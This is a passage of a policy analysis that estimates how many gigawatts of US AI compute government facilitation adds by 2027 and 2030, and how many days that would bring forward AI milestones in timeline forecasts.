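Pike County accounts for 3.6 of the 5.3 gigawatts on federal land in 2030. Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy expected construction to begin that year. Forrester's *SoftBank puts $33bn into AI plant* (2026) describes a ground-breaking ceremony in March, but the county's November terms still listed construction as due to begin in 2026. Grid power will come later than the first gas turbines. The utility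 AEP expects to deliver it from 2029, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank построит 10-ГВт ИИ ЦОД и газовую электростанцию*.

*OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) describes a six-year construction project that would end in about 2032, so the table assumes that half the campus is open by the end of 2030. The campus also has a tenant, OpenAI, while Paducah still had none in July.

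Paducah contributes 0.4 gigawatts in 2030, a third of its planned computing capacity. Savannah River contributes only 0.3 gigawatts because it still has no final lease. The other gigawatt is at two Army bases. Their developers were still negotiating leases when the U.S. Army published *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The Army projected first operations at Fort Bliss, Texas, in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, in fiscal year 2029. It gave no capacity for either base, so the 0.1 gigawatts for 2027 and 1 gigawatt for 2030 are guesses.

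The Army has since offered land at nine more bases and will reject any data center proposal that doesn't include a power plant, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). Bids are due on January 18, 2027. The table counts no compute from these nine bases by 2030, because even Savannah River has no lease yet. It also leaves out the Energy Department's sites in Idaho and Oak Ridge.

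For power plants, the table converts electricity into the IT power it could support. It includes Crane first, then adds Duane Arnold and half of Constellation's uprates by 2030. It also assumes that a quarter of the capacity in Southern's and Alliant's gas projects serves AI by then. This row excludes the 41 gigawatts of requests behind the Texas transmission loan, but the last row includes Texas data centers that do open. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls pipelines of such requests a demand signal that is "useful, but noisy", because how much of them becomes real load depends on the grid.

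### Values for the formula

The additionality formula counts gigawatt-years. For the capacity at a single date it becomes

**additional capacity = (1 − d) × [q × K + (1 − q) × R × m/12]**

where K is the helped capacity open at that date and R is the part that opened during the last twelve months. Acceleration matters only for projects that would otherwise have opened after the date, which is why m multiplies R rather than K.

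| Main form of help | Tipping share, q (low / central / high) | Acceleration, m, in months (low / central / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | 0 / 5% / 15% | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Federal land | 5% / 20% / 50% | 0 / 3 / 12 |
| Loans and grid decisions | 0 / 5% / 30% | 0 / 3 / 12 |
| Tax breaks and permitting | 0.2% / 1% / 3% | 0 / 0 / 1 |

Convening gets low values because Abilene's schedule didn't improve after the White House event and a new tenant took over its expansion within weeks. The high estimate for the tipping share, 15 percent, is roughly Milam County's share of the six later sites. Milam is the site that most plausibly depends on SoftBank.

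Federal land gets the highest tipping shares because of the government-owned power plant in Pike County, though the companies that wanted the site might have built elsewhere. The low estimate for acceleration is zero because the federal leases have not saved any time so far.

Most of the loans followed private contracts and saved borrowers about one percentage point of interest, so their central tipping share is only 5 percent. The high values allow for the possibility that the federal decision giving Crane its grid rights saved years.

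For tax breaks, the shares start from Bartik's range of 2 to 25 percent and Georgia's 30 percent, divided by ten because most projects swayed by a tax break would otherwise have gone to another state. The largest firms can also pay for data centers themselves, and the top five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The central acceleration for this row is zero because most private sites depend on state and local permits, and no study has measured how much time the federal changes saved.

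Displacement in the United States is worldwide displacement multiplied by the American share of the projects that lose out. If a chip shortage makes worldwide displacement complete, and 60 to 75 percent of the projects that lose out are American, displacement in the United States is 0.6 to 0.75. The central value is 0.6 in 2027. By 2030 chipmakers will have had time to expand, so worldwide displacement falls to two-thirds and the American figure to 0.4. The low estimate of additional compute uses 0.75 at both dates. The high estimate uses 0.3, which assumes worldwide displacement of one-half and an American share of 60 percent.

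### The result

For federal land in 2030, the central values give 0.2 × 5.3 + 0.8 × 2.5 × 3/12 = 1.56 gigawatts before displacement. The table repeats this calculation for every row and both dates.

| Gigawatts of IT power in the United States | 2027 low | 2027 central | 2027 high | 2030 low | 2030 central | 2030 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | 0 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
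| Federal land | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.56 | 3.90 |
| Loans and grid decisions | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| Tax breaks and permitting | 0.07 | 0.37 | 2.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Sum before displacement | 0.08 | 0.90 | 4.18 | 0.44 | 3.17 | 10.63 |
| **Additional capacity** | **0.02** | **0.36** | **2.9** | **0.11** | **1.9** | **7.4** |
| Million H100-equivalents | 0.04 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.35 | 6.1 | 24 |
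| Share of US AI capacity | 0.04% | 0.8% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Equivalent share of world AI capacity | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.06% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The central estimate is therefore about a third of a gigawatt at the end of 2027 and about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The low and high columns set every assumption to its extreme at once, which is unlikely, so the true figures are probably well within that range.

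The conversion from gigawatts uses 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for 2027, the ratio Epoch projects for the Abilene expansion. For 2030 it uses 3.2 million, the ratio for the New Mexico site in late 2028. Chips sold in 2029 and 2030 will probably provide more compute per gigawatt, so the 2030 figures may be too low.

Counting all the capacity that received government help would give much larger figures than these estimates. The first three rows have 3.4 gigawatts of gross capacity in 2027 and 15.2 in 2030, about 16 and 11 times the central estimates of additional capacity for those rows. Even the high estimate for them is less than a third of the 2030 total. Using announced capacity would overstate the effect even more, since Stargate's American sites, Pike County, Paducah and Savannah River add up to about 22 gigawatts at full size. If state tax breaks also count as help, nearly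 the whole American buildout qualifies, and the gross figure for 2027 is more than a hundred times the central estimate.

### What moves the estimate most

The next table shows the effect of changing one kind of assumption at a time from its low to its high value, while keeping the others at their central values.

| Assumption changed | 2027 (gigawatts) | 2030 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| All tipping shares | 0.18 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 4.65 |
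| All accelerations | 0.22 to 1.30 | 1.46 to 4.10 |
| Displacement | 0.22 to 0.63 | 0.79 to 2.22 |

Acceleration matters most in 2027, and the tipping shares matter most in 2030. This is expected, because the compute gained from government help fades over time unless the project needed that help to go ahead.

Much of the spread in 2027 comes from uncertainty about how much time general permitting help saves for ordinary private campuses. If it saved one month at every such campus, the United States would have 0.6 gigawatts more at the end of 2027, which is more than everything else in the central estimate combined. The campuses that Epoch AI expects to set the record for IT power between now and March 2028 belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and Meta, and none of them is in the first three rows of the list. A small change in how fast such companies can build affects the total more than a large change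 at the federal sites.

The central case for 2027 assumes that chip supply limits the world's total compute, so the American gain of 0.36 gigawatts comes with an equal loss for other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes the same argument about hosting more compute in Europe. If chips are still the limit in 2030, the central American gain falls from 1.9 to 1.3 gigawatts and the world total again does not change. The central case for 2030 instead assumes that chipmakers make more chips in response. The world then gains about 1.1 gigawatts, but only if the projects that facilitation brings to the United States would not otherwise have gone abroad.

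### Did the trend change?

The world's available AI compute did not rise above its earlier trend in 2025, as it might have after January if government help had added a great deal. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and it roughly tripled in 2025. The big cloud companies' capital spending has also grown at a fairly steady 70 percent a year.

Some measures suggest an acceleration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These rates are equivalent to growth of 2.5 and 3.3 times a year. But the faster period began five months before the White House announcement, and the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Investment in computing infrastructure also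 doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of American GDP by early 2026. Spending that grows 70 percent a year doubles in 16 months, so this increase could have happened without a break in the trend.

Comparing the outcome with an earlier forecast is harder, because the best-documented one came slightly too late. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million at the end of 2027. That implies about 22 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that chipmakers had sold. Its forecasters knew about Stargate, so their projection may already include some of the effect of government facilitation. A forecast from 2024 would be less likely to include that effect, but it would also miss any change in demand since then.

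The steady trend is weak evidence about the effect of the new policies, for two reasons. First, American data centers take about two years to go from approval to their first chips, so most of the capacity that opened in 2025 came from decisions made before the policies. The capacity that opens in 2026 and 2027 will be the first real test. Second, the expected effect is too small to see in the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, while the central estimate of the effect in 2027 is half a percent of the world total. Even if all 3.4 gigawatts in the first three rows were additional, they would be less than 5 percent of that total.

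A jump in spending in 2026 would not show that policy caused it either, because AI revenue jumped too. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent. Firms would have wanted to build much more under any government. With so few quarters of data, no regression could reliably separate the effects of revenue and policy on spending.

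Comparing locations is a better way to separate the effects of revenue and policy. Higher revenue makes firms want more data centers everywhere, while American government help favours American sites. If the American share rose faster than before, that would suggest policy was the cause, unless other countries ran short of power at the same time. This test would need better estimates of that share, which currently range from 50 to 75 percent.

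### Subtracting the hindrance

Governments also stop projects. Yau and colleagues report that local opposition contributed to blocking or stalling 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is about 4.1 gigawatts. Perhaps a third of them would really have opened, judging by how many requests for power developers drop, which leaves 1.4 gigawatts. Suppose they would have opened in 2027, one in ten is lost to the country, and the rest open six months late. The loss at the end of 2027 is then

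**0.4 × 1.4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 6/12) = 0.3 gigawatts**

where 0.4 is the part that other American projects don't make up. Not all of this is the work of governments, since some developers withdraw before a county votes. Tariffs could add a little. In the Carnegie model a moderate tariff on servers costs the owner about half as much as state tax incentives save, so if the incentives tip 1 percent of projects, the tariff might deter half a percent. That would cost about 0.1 gigawatts in 2027.

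These losses roughly cancel the 0.36-gigawatt gain in the central estimate for 2027. If opposition continues at its 2025 rate and the tariff stays, the losses grow to about 1 gigawatt in 2030, and the net gain is about 0.9 gigawatts.

The net figure could be negative. The $156 billion in blocked and stalled projects may not include servers, as developers often quote only the cost of construction. Epoch puts that cost at $12 billion per gigawatt, so the projects would total 13 gigawatts rather than 4.1, and the net effect would be a loss of about 0.7 gigawatts in 2027 and 0.6 in 2030. Opposition may also increase. In an August poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply in four months.

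These figures exclude the Texas pause on grid approvals. The pause should have little effect on 2027, since most projects awaiting approval in late 2026 would open after that year. If Texas has a fifth of new American capacity and its projects stay three months behind schedule, the country would have about 0.6 gigawatts less in 2030. The effect would disappear if Texas caught up after lifting the pause.

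These estimates count only special obstacles, but ordinary permits and grid rules delay nearly every campus. If the average delay is six months, removing it would add about 4 gigawatts in 2027 after displacement, more than the high estimate for all government help. This suggests that speeding up the ordinary process would add more compute than special sites would, though it doesn't justify abolishing the rules, since some of them protect the grid and the neighbours.

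### What experts could add

The weakest inputs are judgements about what firms would have done otherwise, and some people know much more about this than public documents show. Lenders know which projects they turned down, site selectors know the second choice on each list, and chip suppliers know who would have received the chips from a cancelled order. Structured expert judgement can collect this knowledge as numerical estimates. RAND brought together 14 federal and industry participants for its workshop on federal sites, but used the workshop to develop guidance for partnerships, not to estimate how much capacity the sites would add.

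In one common version, Cooke's classical model, each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every question. The organisers know, or will soon learn, the answers to some of the questions, such as how many of the gigawatts scheduled for a given quarter opened. Experts get more weight on the questions nobody can check if their ranges contain the known answers about as often as they should and aren't too wide to be useful.

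The questions should be narrow, because a broad one like "How much compute did the government add?" encourages political answers. It is better to ask how many of ten private campuses approved in 2026 would have opened at least a month later without the federal permitting changes, or how many gigawatts OpenAI would have running in 2030 if Pike County had not been available. Experts should answer separately before they discuss their reasons, so that they don't all defer to the most senior person. The panel should also include competitors of the firms that received help, because a developer that wants another lease has a reason to exaggerate what the last one achieved.

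If such a panel concluded that general permitting help saves private campuses at most a week and that state tax breaks are decisive for no more than 1.5 percent of projects nationally, the high estimate for 2027 would fall from 2.9 to 1.8 gigawatts.

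## What the range means for AI timeline forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. More compute should make that date earlier. In the central estimate, government help accounts for 0.8 percent of American AI capacity at the end of 2027 and 1.8 percent at the end of 2030. The 2027 share converts to roughly three days of progress and the 2030 share to roughly two weeks, if the extra capacity arrives in time and goes to a company building advanced AI.

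### What developers do with compute

Timeline models include up to three uses of compute in AI research. Training runs produce new models, and larger runs generally produce more capable ones. Experiments are smaller runs that test ideas for better algorithms. Developers also use compute to run AI systems that do research, for instance by writing code.

Forecasters combine hardware and software into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result from half as many operations doubles the effective compute of later training runs. Extra chips enlarge the next training run and also speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises the effective compute of later runs. The second effect may be larger, because final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research compute, according to Epoch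 AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

### From a percentage to a number of days

If compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by a factor of g^(n/12) in n months. A one-off increase by a fraction x gives developers the compute they would otherwise have had n months later, where g^(n/12) equals 1 + x. Taking logarithms gives

**n = 12 × ln(1 + x) / ln(g)**

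An extra 10 percent of compute puts developers about 1.0 month ahead if compute triples every year, 0.7 months if it grows fivefold, and 2.8 months if it grows only 1.5-fold. The lead is shorter when growth is fast because developers would soon have had the extra compute anyway.

The table applies this to the estimates. Threefold annual growth is close to the recent growth of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. The 1.5-fold rate represents a future slowdown.

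| Estimate | Share of US capacity due to help | Days gained at g = 5 | At g = 3 | At g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 low | 0.04% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2027 central | 0.8% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2027 high | 6.5% | 15 | 22 | 61 |
| 2030 low | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2030 central | 1.8% | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 2030 high | 6.9% | 16 | 24 | 64 |

The capacity figures behind the estimates imply that compute grows about 2.5-fold in 2027 and 1.65-fold in 2030. At those rates, the central estimates amount to a gain of 3 days in 2027 and 13 days in 2030, and the high estimates amount to 27 and 52 days.

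These figures are probably too high, because the formula credits compute with all the progress in software. It values an extra 10 percent of compute at 1.2 months. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency is currently growing fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the extra 10 percent would be worth 0.45 months if it only enlarged the training run. It also allows more experiments, which raise its value to about 0.75 months after a year and 0.9 in the long run, using the middle of METR's ranges and ignoring automation.

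The table also assumes that the added American capacity is a net gain for AI developers. In the central case for 2027, other countries lose what the United States gains. American companies can rent compute abroad, so their net gain could be close to zero.

### A one-off increase or faster growth

As long as compute keeps growing at the same rate, a one-off increase brings a milestone forward by the same number of months however distant it is. Policies that speed up projects work this way. If every campus opens a month sooner, the whole growth curve moves forward by a month, so a milestone can't arrive more than about a month earlier.

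Faster compute growth brings milestones forward by more the longer it lasts. A milestone that needs eight times the compute available at the end of 2027 would take another 5.1 years to reach if compute grows 1.5-fold a year and 4.4 years if it grows 1.6-fold, a difference of more than eight months. But after three years, the faster rate would give developers 21 percent more compute than the slower one, about three times the high estimate for 2030.

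Very little of the estimated effect comes from faster growth. In the central case, government help raises the growth of American compute between 2027 and 2030 from about 1.779-fold to 1.785-fold a year. In the high case, the share of compute due to government help barely changes between 2027 and 2030, so almost all the effect is a one-time increase.

### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown in compute growth could delay AI by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the delay using METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

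Their model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. Software improves as developers run more experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, software efficiency settles into growth at a fixed multiple of that rate. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, so each doubling of effective compute must lengthen the horizon by the same factor. It follows that

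**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)**

where growth is measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

The steady trends are compatible with this model but don't prove it, because anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit just as well. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

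Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

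Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information in September 2025. These imply that OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues extended the 2029–2030 rate indefinitely. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown are not delayed, so the longest tasks have the longest delays. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

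The scenario is mainly illustrative, and some of its inputs are out of date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continued, AI would reach more milestones before 2028, so the slowdown would delay fewer.

### Could government help prevent one?

The estimates are based on worldwide AI capacity growing from 75 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2027 to 180 at the end of 2030. If capacity instead kept growing at the 2026 rate of 2.25-fold a year, it would reach about 850 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The high estimate of what American help adds, 7.4 gigawatts, would close about 1 percent of the gap between 180 and 850.

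Money is a large part of what limits compute growth. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, investment would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. Even Southern Company's $26.5 billion federal loan package is less than 3 percent of one year's investment.

Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. It expected Meta's Hyperion campus, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years. If slow construction causes the slowdown, government help looks more promising, but how much it adds depends on whether developers wait for each cluster to prove itself before starting a larger one. They don't seem to wait. OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio before Abilene was finished, and when developers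 build in parallel, faster construction brings only a one-off gain. If they did wait, and each cluster was ten times as large as the last and took three years, compute would grow 2.2-fold a year. Cutting each step by six months would raise that to 2.5-fold.

A government could help prevent a milder slowdown if it were caused by a shortage of grid connections while chips were plentiful. No evidence so far shows that the current federal programs could do this, since chips probably limited the world total in 2026 and the federal land leases haven't yet saved any time. It is easier to see how a government might cause a slowdown, for example by extending a pause on grid approvals like the one in Texas.

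### Capacity that arrives too late

A campus can contribute to an AI milestone only if it opens before the milestone is reached. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly more in its next update.

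Few of the federally supported campuses will be running by mid-2028. Developers also need time to turn new chips into a better model, so a milestone in mid-2028 depends mainly on compute that is running by 2027. Abilene could contribute, but the White House announcement probably added little compute there.

In an earlier version of the AI Futures Model, the effect of stopping all growth in training and experiment compute depended heavily on when it stopped. With Kokotajlo's parameters, that version predicted an Automated Coder in 2030. Stopping growth at the start of 2027 delayed it to 2039, but stopping at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031. By 2029, most of the compute behind the milestone was already in place, and missing experiments take time to slow software progress.

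Later capacity still matters if the forecasts are too early. According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, who works on the AI Futures Model, gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. That leaves a 40 percent chance that the milestone comes after January 2030, when the federal campuses could contribute. METR's median forecast for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032. Capacity from the early 2030s could also affect how quickly AI improves after an Automated Coder, because experiment compute is then the main bottleneck in the AI Futures Model.

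### What one developer can use

The first company to reach a milestone will do so with its own share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. While others use so much of the total, a leading developer can outbid them and increase its compute faster than the total grows, and a slightly larger total helps it only by making compute a little cheaper.

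This room for growth could disappear within a few years. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives the same rate for Anthropic's spending on compute. If the two companies together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and all these rates held, they would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and around 80 percent after five. From then on they could grow only about as fast as the world's compute, and national capacity would matter more to them.

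Until then, it matters a good deal who gets the added capacity. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts of facility power, it would have about 9 gigawatts for computing. If all 0.36 gigawatts of the central estimate went to OpenAI, the company would gain about 11 days at fourfold annual growth. It would gain more than three months from all 2.9 gigawatts of the high estimate, but only if it received nearly all the benefit of tax breaks and faster permits across the country.

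Private deals can have a larger effect than the central estimate for government facilitation. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had at least a million at the end of 2025, so the deal increased its compute by up to 30 percent, or nine to ten weeks of growth at its recent pace. The deal moved compute from one company to another without adding to the world's total, and a government can do the same by influencing which company gets a campus.

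An AI developer may not get all of its parent company's compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that much of Google's compute goes to cloud customers or other internal uses rather than to its AI lab, Google DeepMind. So a tax break for a Google data center campus may help fund compute that one of DeepMind's competitors uses.

Developers also have to divide their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Developers may therefore use much of any added compute to run existing models, which helps research only indirectly, through revenue.

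### Compute in the AI Futures Model and GATE

The AI Futures Model simulates how fast AI research advances, given a projection of the leading developer's compute and workforce. The December 2025 version put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, about five years later than the group's previous model. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of that change, and treating compute for experiments as an input to software progress accounted for another year. Since revising the whole growth path moved the date by about a year, the effect of a 1 or 2 percent change in compute would be too small to distinguish from the model's other uncertainties.

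The current version also simulates the leading model's training run, so better software helps only once a developer has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project made this change partly to test policies that reduce compute. In one test, a tenfold cut in a company's research compute slowed progress about sixfold in the median case, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation held for small changes, 1.8 percent more compute would speed up progress by 1.4 percent, or ten days over two years. A tenfold cut is weak evidence about such a small increase, but the result is close to that of the simple conversion.

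A projection of actual compute already includes whatever government help adds, so moving the model's dates forward by the days in the table would count that help twice. The days are better read as the expected delay if the help stopped. The model's compute projections date from December 2025, and Halstead now expects more AI investment than he did then. That increase could easily outweigh the effect of government help.

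*GATE* (2025), the technical paper for Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes a simulated planner who decides how much the world invests in compute, research and other capital. The planner divides compute between training AI and running it. AI then automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. If a user added a gigawatt to this economy, the planner could respond by investing less elsewhere, so the model includes a form of displacement.

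The nearest equivalent to facilitation in GATE is a reduction in adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding compute quickly. Loan guarantees might fit GATE's optional setting for investors who hold back because they are uncertain about AI. However, GATE models a single world economy, so it can't show the effect of moving a data center from Norway to South Carolina.

GATE's results also make government programs look tiny. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), says investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20 percent of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch calls unrealistic. The central estimate for 2030 would cost about $72 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt, less than half a percent of the planner's annual spending. Epoch warns that GATE's outputs are not its forecasts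 and that the model is more useful for broad patterns than for numbers.

### Software, feedback and pauses

Software progress could make the effect of extra compute even smaller. In most runs of the AI Futures Model, software accounts for most of the progress toward AI that can do almost everything people can. Extra chips matter less if a few researchers with good ideas can sustain that software progress, but if it comes mainly from experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a chip shortage slows it too. They estimate that software efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

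AI systems that do research could increase or reduce the value of extra compute. They need chips to run on, and early gains can compound as better AI produces better algorithms. But if progress depends only on how good the AI already is, a company that starts a week ahead stays a week ahead, although its lead in ability grows because each week brings more progress.

Later compute would matter much less if AI could keep accelerating its own research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume it can't. In 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, once AI had fully automated the research, better choices of research direction were enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before unless compute or coding also improved, so new data centers would still help.

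Developers can also choose to slow down, as some did when they paused training in 2026. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out such pauses. A two-week pause that stopped all progress would cancel the central gain for 2030. The actual delay could be shorter than the pause, since new chips keep arriving and researchers may be able to continue other work. But if a developer is waiting for better safeguards before it trains its next model, extra chips won't let training start sooner, though they might shorten the run.
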